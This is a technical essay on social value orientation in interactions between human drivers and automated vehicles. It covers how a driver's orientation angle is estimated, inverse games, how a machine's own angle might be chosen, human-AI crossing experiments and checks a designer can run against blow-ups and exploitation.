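| Person's own weight p₁ | Angle | Machine with p₂ = 2 | Machine with p₂ = 6 | Empty parked car (p₂ = 0) |
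|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −45° | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0° | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 27° | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 56° | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.55 |

A program that assumes p₁ = 2 for everyone would report 45° for all five. The person in the second row is selfish and keeps away only out of caution. The program would later predict a gap of 1.67 between this person and a vehicle with p₂ = 6, but the actual gap would be 1.25.

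Conversely, a selfish person who hardly minds closeness, with p₁ = 0.5, would get an angle of −37° and be mistaken for a competitive one. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes the related criticism that a single SVO scale confuses reckless drivers, who care little about themselves or others, with selfish ones. Its traffic generator uses two separate axes.

Watching for longer does not solve the problem if both players commit to their actions at the start, because the same sum appears at every time step. In feedback play, a considerate person also takes into account how much the machine will have to move in response, which could in principle reveal the angle. But a selfish person with foresight anticipates the machine's response too, and can appear to have an angle of 23° from foresight alone, as the selfish leader did in the earlier example.

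The difficulty is not specific to this game. Suppose a person minimises J₁ + tan θ · J₂, and choose any other angle θ′. A person with that angle and the own cost

J₁ + (tan θ − tan θ′) · J₂

would behave in exactly the same way. Movement alone is therefore compatible with every angle below 90°. An estimate depends on what the engineer assumes people want for themselves, and if the program uses the same learned reward for every driver, anything unusual about one driver's wishes ends up in that driver's angle.

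#### Observations that would separate them

One remedy, suggested by the last two columns of the table, is to observe the same person with partners who mind closeness to different degrees. Increasing p₂ from 2 to 6 changes the sum by 4 tan θ₁, so dividing the change by 4 gives tan θ₁. A selfish person, even a cautious one, does not react to the difference between partners. Observing the person near an empty parked car gives p₁ directly.

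Both comparisons require p₁ to stay the same, which it may not do in traffic. Drivers might keep further from a cyclist than from a van because the cyclist is more vulnerable, or because they fear the consequences of a collision for themselves. A moving car is also less predictable than a parked one. The cleanest comparison would change only what the other party has to lose, for example by showing the driver whether an automated car has a passenger.

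The person also has to notice the difference, because people act on what they believe about the other's cost. For example, a driver who doesn't let an ambulance through may not have seen it. SocialDriveGen argues that drivers mostly can't see where another vehicle is going or how urgent its trip is, so their concern can extend only to things they can infer, such as the other driver's safety and comfort.

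Observing favours that benefit only the other driver would also help. A driver in a queue who stops short of a side road to let another car out is no safer for it, so caution is a poor explanation.

The distinction between caution and kindness does not always matter. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that classifies drivers as aggressive or conservative by how many seconds they leave to the vehicle ahead. In its simulations, aggressive drivers leave about one second on average and conservative drivers two. The automated car updates its assessment as it approaches, and in one scenario it merges ahead of a conservative driver who is further back instead of an aggressive one who is nearer. The car can use a large gap whatever the driver's reason for leaving it, but the reason matters when the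 car's plan depends on the driver giving something up.

### Inverse games

Schwarting and colleagues' method estimates one number per driver. Inverse game methods are more ambitious and try to recover the players' whole cost functions from an observed equilibrium. For quadratic costs, this is often a matter of solving linear equations. In the two-position game, each observation of the person gives one equation in q, p₁ and tan θ₁, if the observer knows the target and p₂:

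q(u₁ − r₁) − p₁(u₁ − u₂) − tan θ₁ · p₂(u₁ − u₂) = 0

Multiplying all three unknowns by the same factor changes nothing here, so the observer has to fix the scale, for instance by setting q = 20. While p₂ is constant, the coefficients of p₁ and tan θ₁ have a fixed ratio, so more observations don't help separate these two unknowns. Observations at two different values of p₂ are enough to separate them. If the target is also unknown, it helps to vary the machine's position, since the person's reaction to that position depends on the weights but not on the target.

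Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier work in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*. Researchers can now recover players' cost functions from noisy and incomplete observations, for open-loop and feedback play, and for players who only roughly optimise. Most have tested their methods in simulation, on one manoeuvre or on short predictions.

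#### A driver game fitted to 819 vehicles

Khakpour and colleagues fitted a game to the recorded paths of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Each driver has their own ten parameters, including a preferred speed, a reaction delay and a weight on avoiding conflicts with crossing traffic. The program solves the game with one set of parameters, compares the result with the recording and uses the error to choose the next set. The fitted game reproduces the recorded paths with an average error of 1.00 metre.

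Khakpour and colleagues tested which parameters could be determined from the recordings by varying them one at a time for 120 of the vehicles and solving the game again. Changing the weight on keeping to the preferred speed made the fit noticeably worse for every driver. Changing the conflict weight made no noticeable difference for 71% of the drivers who had someone to conflict with, because the recorded vehicles rarely came close enough for it to matter. The conflict term acts over about 3 metres, and the median predicted separation was 9 to 13 metres.

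The weight still matters when vehicles come close. In 93 simulated encounters with much tighter timing, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share ending in a collision from 43% to 12%. The preferences that matter most in a near miss may therefore be the hardest to estimate from ordinary traffic data. An SVO angle estimated from the same recordings would have the same problem, because the angle is also visible only when drivers affect each other.

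Khakpour and colleagues compared three versions of their model rather than estimating an angle. In the main version, each driver minimises their own cost and anticipates the others. In the cooperative version, all drivers minimise the sum of their costs, as two prosocial players would. In the independent version, drivers assume that nobody will react to them.

| Version | Fit to the recordings (m) | Prediction for drivers near others (m) | Prediction for drivers not near others (m) |
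|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested game | 1.00 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 1.03 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 1.05 | 8.04 | 7.31 |

All three models fit the recordings almost equally well. They differ more when predicting vehicles they were not fitted to, given only the starting situation and the route. These prediction errors are much larger, mostly because the predicted vehicles arrive too early or too late. The self-interested game has the lowest error for drivers who have someone to interact with, by over 0.4 metres. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers are best described as anticipating each other while pursuing their own objectives.

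This is evidence against full cooperation, but not against milder concern for others, since nobody tested an angle between 0° and 45°. The drivers' own cost functions also include terms for keeping clear of others, which can capture some of their concern for other people. When the models were also given each vehicle's end point, the cooperative version had a slightly lower error than the self-interested game (4.09 against 4.33 metres), though that difference could be chance.

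### Learning preferences when the payoffs are known

Laboratory games avoid much of the confusion because the experimenter knows what each choice gives to each person. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people learn about each other's preferences in two-option dictator games in *Inferring Hidden Motives*. In one experiment, 83 students watched four computer characters with fixed preferences make choices, then predicted their next choices. The table shows how three of the characters respond to offers that change their own and the other player's payoff.

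| Change for self / other | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 / +2 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| +2 / +4 | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| −2 / +4 | accepts | refuses | refuses |

Responses to the second and third offers together are enough to identify which of the three is choosing, but the response to the first doesn't help. Much of what a car's sensors record in traffic is like the first offer, because slowing down to avoid a crash is good for both drivers.

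In a second experiment, 73 students played each other with all payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5, which made it possible to estimate separate weights for altruism, envy and guilt, where guilt means disliking being ahead. The students valued their own payoff about three times as much as the other person's, which corresponds to an angle of about 18° if one ignores envy and guilt. Wanting to be ahead and wanting others to do badly were largely unrelated, although a single angle combines them. Payoffs in traffic are neither known nor random, so estimating all these weights for a driver would take many more encounters than a car ever has with a stranger.

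Stanley and colleagues also found that a model with gradual beliefs described the students' predictions better than one in which the students sorted others into a few types. The model updates beliefs using Bayes' rule, so the new probability of each candidate orientation is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the latest choice given that orientation. Zhou and colleagues update their estimates of drivers' angles in the same way.

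#### Planning with an uncertain estimate

Schwarting and colleagues' car plans with only the most likely angle, ignoring how uncertain that estimate is. In *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) keep a probability for each type of driver, such as aggressive or conservative, and minimise the expected cost over all the types.

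In the two-position game this makes little difference, because the machine's best response depends only on the person's average position. It matters a great deal at a left turn, where the oncoming driver may either stop or keep going. The average of those is a driver who slows down slightly, and planning for that driver would be dangerous.

Huang and colleagues assume that all players hold the same beliefs about each player's type, because they have all seen the same movements. This assumption is doubtful when one player is a person and the other is a machine. Few drivers know that an autonomous car beside them is estimating their orientation, and even fewer could say what the estimate is.

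### An angle that changes within one merge

In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the driver in the target lane looks selfish after two seconds and leaves too small a gap. At five seconds, this driver drops back and looks more prosocial. Once the other car has merged, the driver closes the gap and looks selfish again. On the slider measure, by contrast, Frei and colleagues found that only 14% to 22% of people changed category between sessions held a week to two years apart.

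A psychological measure can describe both a lasting trait and a passing state. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* treats SVO as both, and its participants completed the SVO slider a week before the experiment, as a baseline, and again during it. The moment-by-moment SVO angles in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* are even closer to a state. But a driver's estimated angle can also change when the driver's orientation does not.

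An estimate of a driver's angle can change even when the angle itself doesn't, partly because the time saved by yielding changes during a merge. Suppose a driver has a constant angle of 20°, and so weighs the other driver's time at 0.36 of their own. Early in the merge, letting the other car in would delay this driver by 3 seconds and save the other driver 5, so this driver doesn't yield. As the other car's lane runs out, yielding would still delay this driver by 3 seconds but would save the other driver 15, so this driver yields. A program that still puts the saving at 5 seconds would wrongly estimate that the driver's angle had risen from below 31° to above it.

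The driver may also have noticed the other car late. Khakpour and colleagues estimate that drivers take a median of 1.3 seconds to respond to a change in another vehicle's movement. A considerate driver who has not yet responded behaves the same way as a selfish one.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a car travels steadily at about 7 metres per second while a faster one prepares to merge into its lane. The slow car stays slow, and its estimated angle climbs from about 0° to about 135°. After the merge it speeds up, and the estimate falls to about 23°. Taken literally, 135° means that the driver wanted to be worse off. A simpler explanation is that traffic ahead kept the car slow, and the program wrongly counted this as generosity.

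Zhou and colleagues assume that the angle stays constant during a short encounter, as does multiplying probabilities by Bayes' rule. This makes it hard to follow real changes. If five observations in a row each favour prosocial over selfish by nine to one, the odds reach 59,049 to one, and it takes five equally strong observations in the other direction to bring them back to even. If the program instead moves its probabilities a tenth of the way back to even before each new observation, two contrary observations are enough to make selfish the more likely orientation. But a program that discounts earlier observations this quickly tracks the driver's current behaviour and can't learn much about the driver's character.

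A car that needs to know whether a gap will open in the next two seconds may need only the other driver's current behaviour. Knowing the driver's orientation would help before the encounter begins or when the situation changes, but how strongly orientation influences driving is unclear. *Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) compared drivers' questionnaire scores with how likely they said they were to speed in various situations. Among more prosocial drivers, a habit of risky driving was less closely linked to speeding in the West Midlands and more closely linked to it in Athens, while orientation made less difference in Valencia. The study measured self-reported speeding rather than how people treat another driver, but its results suggest that the same orientation angle means different things in different places.

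The drivers in the NGSIM recordings never took a slider test, so nobody can check their estimated angles against one. A proper study would give drivers the slider test and then record each of them in many merges, both as the merging driver and as the driver already in the lane. If a driver's earlier merges predicted their later ones better than the average for that role did, the estimate would reflect a lasting trait. Comparing the estimates with the slider scores would then show whether that trait is orientation or something else, such as caution.

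## Choosing the machine's own orientation

An engineer can only estimate the person's orientation angle, but can choose the machine's. The machine could be selfish or have a fixed prosocial angle of 45°. It could also mirror the person by adopting the angle it estimates for them, or complement them by adopting 90° minus that angle, so that a car would be altruistic toward a selfish driver.

The table compares these rules in the two-position game with q = 20 and p = 2, assuming the machine's estimate is correct. Each entry gives the person's cost and then the machine's, and lower is better.

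| Machine's rule | Person at −45° | Person at 0° | Person at 30° | Person at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1.23 / −1.11 | −1.41 / −1.41 | −1.36 / −1.63 | −1.22 / −1.84 |
| Fixed at 45° | −1.56 / −0.94 | −1.84 / −1.22 | −1.82 / −1.45 | −1.67 / −1.67 |
| Mirroring | −1.00 / −1.00 | −1.41 / −1.41 | −1.60 / −1.60 | −1.67 / −1.67 |
| Complementing | not defined | no equilibrium | −2.32 / −0.78 | −1.67 / −1.67 |

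With a selfish person, raising the machine's orientation from 0° to 45° lowers the joint cost from −2.81 to −3.06. The person's cost falls, while the machine's own cost rises by a smaller amount. The joint cost is lowest when the machine is at about 48°, so a fixed 45° is close to the best the machine can do for the pair on its own.

Mirroring gives the person a reason to be considerate. Someone who cared only about their own cost, and knew that the machine would copy their angle, would do best by acting as if they were at 45°. Against a machine fixed at 45°, the same person would do best by acting as if they were at only 14°. But mirroring a competitive person leaves both sides worse off than if the machine were selfish.

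If the machine complements the person, so that their angles add up to 90°, both minimise the same mixture of costs, but that mixture favours whoever is more selfish. With a person at 30°, the machine goes to 60° and bears so much of the burden that the joint cost is −3.10, compared with −3.28 for a machine at 45°. The rule only works for people above about 7°, so it fails with a selfish person. The gap becomes infinite when the machine reaches 82.9°, and above 83.7° the machine has no best response.

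The machine has less choice of orientation when distance matters more. With p = 6, blow-ups occur where the tangents of the two angles add up to 4/3. A selfish machine therefore stays short of the blow-up with people at angles below 53.1°, a mirroring machine with people below 33.7°, and a machine at 45° only with people below 18.4°. A complementing machine is past the blow-up whatever the person's angle, because the tangents of two angles that add up to 90° always sum to at least 2. Even with a selfish person, a machine at 45° ends up 10 units away, and its own cost is 60 instead of −13.

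### When consideration pays for itself

A designer who cares only about the machine's own cost should still not choose exactly 0°. With p = 2 and a selfish person, the machine's cost is lowest when its angle is 6.3°, because the person responds to the machine moving farther out by moving outwards too, by a ninth of a unit for every unit the machine moves, which benefits the machine. The machine gains only about 0.002, while the person gains about 0.04. At angles up to 12°, the machine can give some weight to the person's cost without doing worse than at 0°.

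The tangent of 6.3° is one ninth, which equals the person's rate of response. An observer would attribute this angle to a selfish machine with foresight, for the reason given earlier for selfish leaders. With p = 6 the person responds more strongly, and the machine's best angle rises to 23°, as in that earlier example.

Economists have studied this effect in the evolution of preferences. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1998) assume that people act rationally on their preferences, but that preferences spread according to how well their holders do materially. An altruist does worse than a selfish person would against an opponent whose behavior is fixed, but may do better if the opponent reacts to the altruism. Bester and Güth conclude that whether altruism or selfishness prevails depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. With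 complements, when one player does more of something, it becomes worthwhile for the other to do more of it too. Outward moves in the two-position game are complements, and each one helps the other player, so altruism benefits the altruist.

If two designers each chose the best angle for their own machine, given the other's choice, both would settle at 7.2° when p = 2. Each machine's cost would be −1.45, slightly better than the selfish cost of −1.41. When p = 6, no such pair of angles exists, because each designer's increase gives the other a reason to make a larger one, until the equilibrium diverges.

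This argument has two important limits. The first is that it can also favour hostility. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* covers actions that help the other player, and *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how Bolle and Possajennikov extended the model to actions that harm the other player, where spite can be stable. Possajennikov, in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, finds stable spite for a large set of parameters with quadratic payoffs. A similar incentive exists at a narrow crossing. Other drivers will give way to a car that they know never yields, so a designer who wants only to save the passenger's time has a reason to build one.

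The other limit is that the opponent has to know the player's preferences. Possajennikov shows that with incomplete information only selfish preferences are stable. In the two-position game, if the person expects a selfish machine and chooses a position accordingly, a machine at 6.3° loses about 0.002, as much as it would have gained if the person had known its preferences. When players can see each other's preferences, the theory rules out very little. Herold and Kuzmics subtitled an earlier version of their paper "Almost anything is stable", and they let preferences depend on the opponent's type, as a mirroring machine's do.

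Other drivers can't directly observe a car's orientation angle. A fleet of cars that look alike and run the same software should still be easier to learn about than the same number of human drivers, because what a person learns from one car applies to the next. A manufacturer therefore has more to gain than an individual driver from a reputation for being either considerate or intimidating.

### Who goes first

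The two-position game has one equilibrium, and the players can share the work of making room. At a crossing, one player has to go first and the other has to wait. Complementary behaviour makes more sense there, because two players who behave identically either collide or both stop.

Yi Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University studied this with a computer game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (July 2026). One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that cross at a right angle. The players can speed up, slow down or hold their speed, but cannot steer. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. In a collision, both lose their remaining points, and the vehicle's player gets −100 and the pedestrian's −150.

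The 96 participants came in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other while the third played against a simple program, and nobody knew who their partner was. This produced 3,456 games between people, each lasting about six seconds. The starting positions and speeds sometimes favoured one side. Participants were paid according to their final ranking, which may have made them more competitive than the points alone would have.

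In the best games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In worse ones, both accelerated before one gave way, or both accelerated and then braked. Yang and colleagues computed an orientation angle for each player throughout every game. In the best games, the two angles quickly reached a sum of about 90°, with one player near the selfish end and the other near the altruistic end. In collisions, the sum stayed below 90°.

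#### What the sum of 90° measures

The angle comes entirely from motion. Let v₁ and v₂ be the players' current speeds, a₁ and a₂ their average speeds so far, and m the average speed of all participants. The pedestrian's speeds are doubled to make them comparable with the vehicle's. The definition then amounts to

tan θ₁ = exp(a₂ − a₁ − v₁ + m)

tan θ₂ = exp(a₁ − a₂ − v₂ + m)

A player who is slow now, or has been slower than the other so far, gets a large angle. The two angles add up to 90° when the product of their tangents is 1. In that product the past averages cancel:

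tan θ₁ · tan θ₂ = exp(2m − v₁ − v₂)

The sum is therefore 90° exactly when the two current speeds average m. It is lower when the players are faster than usual on average and higher when they are slower.

Suppose m is 3, which is also both players' average starting speed on this scale. If the vehicle has sped up to 4, the pedestrian has slowed to 2, and their averages so far are equal, their angles are 20° and 70°, which sum to 90°. The sum is also 90° if both players hold a starting speed of 3, since each then has an angle of 45°. But if their starting positions were evenly matched, they would arrive at the same moment and collide.

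This angle partly describes who yielded, so its link to successful yielding is not surprising. A pedestrian who stops gets a high angle whether they stopped out of fear or kindness. The result also does not confirm the theory that players whose angles add up to 90° share an objective. That theory concerns the weights players put on each other's costs, and 90 appears in both only because of how the two angles happen to be defined.

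#### The live test

The sum is still useful for choosing what to do next. Yang and colleagues turned it into a rule called "value alignment", under which the agent speeds up if both players are hanging back early on and slows down if both are rushing later on. They combined this rule with two other principles. Under outcome predictability, the agent acts decisively if it stays unclear for too long who will go first. Under advantage awareness, a player with a head start should use it, and the vehicle should be more assertive because it loses less in a collision.

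They first tested the principles on five small language models, which took over from a human player at 6,924 moments in the recorded games. Without the principles, four of the models had a higher predicted risk of collision than people. The fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, had a lower risk but went first less often. With the principles, three models had a lower risk than people and went first about as often.

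Language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network to copy the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 24 people then played 72 games each against four versions of the agent, believing that their partners were human. The version with all three principles and its human partners had a combined score 43% higher than that of human pairs.

The reported percentages imply that this agent scored about 52 points and its human partner 68, compared with about 42 each when two people played, so both gained but the person gained more. A version whose prompt only described it as afraid of collisions did nearly as well, with a total about 28% above that of human pairs. Much of the improvement over people therefore came from crashing less, which requires no notion of orientation.

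Yang and colleagues also tested the principles separately, but only on the recorded games and in games between copies of the agent. Each principle alone reduced the predicted risk of collision, and all three together reduced it most. Advantage awareness added little on the recorded games, but agents without it did badly against copies of themselves. Two identical agents need a difference in their situations to decide who goes first, but the value-alignment rule gives both the same instruction. The live test did not include agents with only some of the principles, so it is unclear how much of the 43% is due to the angle.

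A further test compared two agents trained by reinforcement learning. One learned from the game's score and related signals. The other also received penalties for unpredictable outcomes and for angle sums far from 90°, a bonus for the pair's total welfare, and twice the penalty for collision risk. The second agent's predicted risk of collision fell to about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the first, and it had the highest total in a tournament of ten agents. Because the agents' training signals differed in several ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the angle.

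The rule that the vehicle should be more assertive may describe how people behave, but it calls for caution because it gives priority to whoever would be hurt less. A machine with an orientation of 45° would weigh the pedestrian's loss equally with its own, so being hurt less would give it no reason to push ahead.

People could also learn to exploit these agents. An agent that slows down whenever both players are rushing will give way to anyone who always rushes. Each participant played each version only 18 times, mixed in with games against the other versions, and did not know it was a machine, so the experiment could not show what regular users would do.

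### Policies that learn with an angle

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) put the orientation angle into the reward from which simulated cars learn to drive. The reward weights a car's own performance by the cosine of the angle and other vehicles' performance by the sine. A second angle divides the concern for others between automated cars and human drivers. The researchers set this second angle to 45° because both kinds of vehicle carry people or goods.

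The test is a motorway merge in which a vehicle on the ramp hits a barrier unless the cars on the motorway open a gap. Standard traffic models simulate the human drivers. When the merging vehicle was human-driven, most merges failed if the automated cars were selfish or cared only about each other, but 12.2% failed if the automated cars also cared about human drivers. One automated car typically learned to slow down and change lanes to make space while the others sped up. Both the human-driven and the automated vehicles travelled further on average than with selfish automated cars.

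Toghi and colleagues trained cars with many different angles between 0° and 90°. An intermediate angle gave the fewest crashes and failed merges. But when only one car was considerate, 74.4% of merges failed. They designed the scenario so that no car could help on its own, so the figure is weak evidence of how often one considerate car is not enough on real roads. It does show that an angle that works for a fleet may achieve nothing when only one car uses it.

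Including the effect on others in a machine's reward can also make learning easier. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulate commuters who choose between two routes every day. They reward each automated car for a short trip and penalise it for the delay it causes others, which they measure by rerunning the simulation without that car.

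| Cars learn from | Automated cars' trips (s) | Human drivers' trips (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own travel time | 62–66 | 64–70 |
| Their own time and the delay they cause everyone | 58–59 | 51–52 |

The ranges cover three learning methods. The considerate cars saved time, although the human drivers saved more. In this network, the best outcome for each driver is also the best for everyone. Psarou and colleagues note that this is rare in complex systems. Selfish cars could have reached the same result, but they failed to learn it because each was adjusting to others that were also still learning. Where private and common interests conflict, as on Brown's bridge, considerate cars can lose time with no benefit.

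None of these simulations includes real people, and the fleet learned to exploit the habits of the modeled drivers. The results are therefore evidence about what a considerate fleet can achieve if people drive like the models.

### Which machines people prefer

People seem to prefer considerate machines as partners. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play a game called Coins with agents trained to be selfish (0°) or prosocial (45°). Two players move around a room and pick up coins in their own colour or the other player's. In the basic version, a player gains one point for any coin, but taking one of the other player's coins also makes that player lose two points. A player should therefore leave the other's coins only if its angle is above 27°. The selfish agents took coins of both colours, while the prosocial ones learned to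 leave most of the other player's coins.

In two studies, people compared four agents, two prosocial and two selfish. One of each pair made half of its moves at random, which made it look less competent. People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. In a third study, 301 people played once with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The odds that they chose the agent roughly doubled with each extra point they had given it for warmth. These ratings predicted their choices better than their scores in the game did.

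In the first two studies, people favoured agents that seemed less competent, and in the third, perceived competence made no clear difference. McKee and colleagues had not expected this and leave the explanation open. Part of the reason may be that a skilful selfish agent does more damage than a clumsy one, although the effect remained after they accounted for scores.

Some participants felt guilty about taking points from the prosocial agents. One wrote that an agent's niceness "made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Another admitted taking an agent's coins because it was easy. McKee and colleagues note that the guilt conflicts with Karpus and colleagues' finding that people readily exploit cooperative machines. In Coins, people could spend a full minute watching an agent pass up coins, which may make its consideration for them harder to ignore than a single choice in a trust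 game.

For a designer, the 27° threshold matters as much as the preference. A machine at 6°, the best angle for a selfish designer in the two-position game, would take every coin, and people would presumably dislike it as much as one at 0°. At small angles, a machine does only those favours that barely reduce its own payoff. The study measured the preferences of the machine's partner, but the passenger or owner chooses the car, and a passenger who is late may prefer a less considerate one.

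### Checks for a designer

#### Comparable units

Mismatched scales can undo the benefit of a well-chosen angle. If the designer of a machine at 45° accidentally doubles a selfish person's cost, the joint cost with p = 2 is −2.78, slightly worse than the −2.81 with a selfish machine. With p = 6, the same error puts the pair beyond the blow-up.

The designer can catch such errors by translating the angle into trades, such as how many seconds of delay the machine would accept to save another driver ten seconds, or how much extra braking it would accept to spare a cyclist a close pass. If the answers look absurd, the units or the angle is wrong. A machine that cannot detect who is in a hurry could consider only other people's safety and comfort, as *SocialDriveGen* assumes human drivers do.

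#### Distance to the nearest blow-up

The designer should compute the equilibrium for every plausible human angle, at least from −45° to 45°, and check both its size and its stability. According to *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, more concern for others can lower the total payoff in a symmetric game only if the equilibrium is unstable. The same holds in the two-position game as long as neither player weighs the other's cost more than their own. Beyond 45°, players can do worse even when the equilibrium is stable. With p = 2, for example, two players at 60° have a stable equilibrium but do worse than two selfish players.

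A quick test is to raise the machine's angle by 5° and see how far the players move. With a selfish person and a machine at 45°, this widens the gap between them by 3% when p = 2, but more than doubles it, from 10 to 23.5, when p = 6. Such sensitivity is a warning sign even if no blow-up lies within the expected range. If only a very small machine angle passes the test, the cost function probably needs changing, for example by making the reward for distance level off.

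#### Limits on actions

In real driving, limits on speed, steering and road width can hide a blow-up by turning an infinite action into an extreme one. The designer should check for this by running the planner with wider limits. If the planned action grows with the limits, the limits are determining the behaviour.

Safety needs constraints that do not depend on the machine's orientation. As the machine's angle increases, the weight on its own cost shrinks, including any term for its passengers' safety, but a hard constraint on collisions is unaffected. Calderone and Oishi draw a comparison with defensive driving, in which people plan for the worst case while still observing the courtesies of the road. A machine can similarly choose among safe plans according to its orientation, without relying on anyone else's kindness to make a plan safe.

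#### Wrong estimates

Every rule except a fixed angle depends on an estimate of the person's angle. With p = 2, a mirroring machine that mistakes a selfish person for a prosocial one raises its own cost from −1.41 to −1.22. If it mistakes a prosocial person for a selfish one, it raises the person's cost by more, from −1.67 to −1.22.

Estimation errors can also build up. Suppose the machine matches the person's orientation but always estimates it 5° too low, and the person matches the machine in turn. If both start at 45°, the machine moves to 40°, the person follows, the machine moves to 35°, and after nine rounds both are selfish, at 0°. Setting a minimum angle for the machine stops the decline.

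Errors in estimating a person's orientation matter most when the machine complements that orientation. If the machine mistakes a person at 30° for one at 10°, it adopts 80° instead of 60°, and the gap grows from 1.8 to 5.7. Complementing the person's current behavior, as Yang and colleagues' agent does, would be safer than jumping to an extreme angle based on an estimate.

#### Exploitation

The simplest way to exploit a considerate machine is to be selfish. In the two-position game the damage is limited, since a machine at 45° does only 0.19 worse than a selfish machine against a selfish person, and 0.17 worse against a competitive one.

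A person can do more harm by exaggerating their needs. Suppose someone whose true p is 2 acts as if it were 4, and the machine learns p from their behaviour. The table lists the person's true cost first, then the machine's.

| Person's behaviour | Selfish machine | Machine at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (p = 2) | −1.41 / −1.41 | −1.84 / −1.22 |
| Exaggerating (p = 4) | −1.22 / −1.84 | −2.40 / −0.40 |

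People who exaggerate how much they mind closeness do worse against a selfish machine, because they have to do the extra moving, but benefit considerably when the machine gives weight to their interests. If the machine instead assumes that p is 2 for everyone, the exaggerator gets −1.67, which is worse than the −1.84 from honesty. However, this assumption gives people who really do mind closeness more, such as nervous cyclists, less consideration than they need. Basing the weights on things that are hard to fake, such as being on a bicycle, would reduce this problem.

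Another defence is to make the machine's generosity depend on how it is treated. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives learning agents both concern for others and a dislike of unequal rewards. Its results suggest that the concern leads agents to contribute, while the dislike of inequality makes the contributions mutual. A car could similarly become less generous towards a driver who keeps cutting in. But it seldom meets the same driver twice, so it would have only a few seconds to judge whether a driver is exploiting it, based on movements that could also come from caution, haste or inattention.
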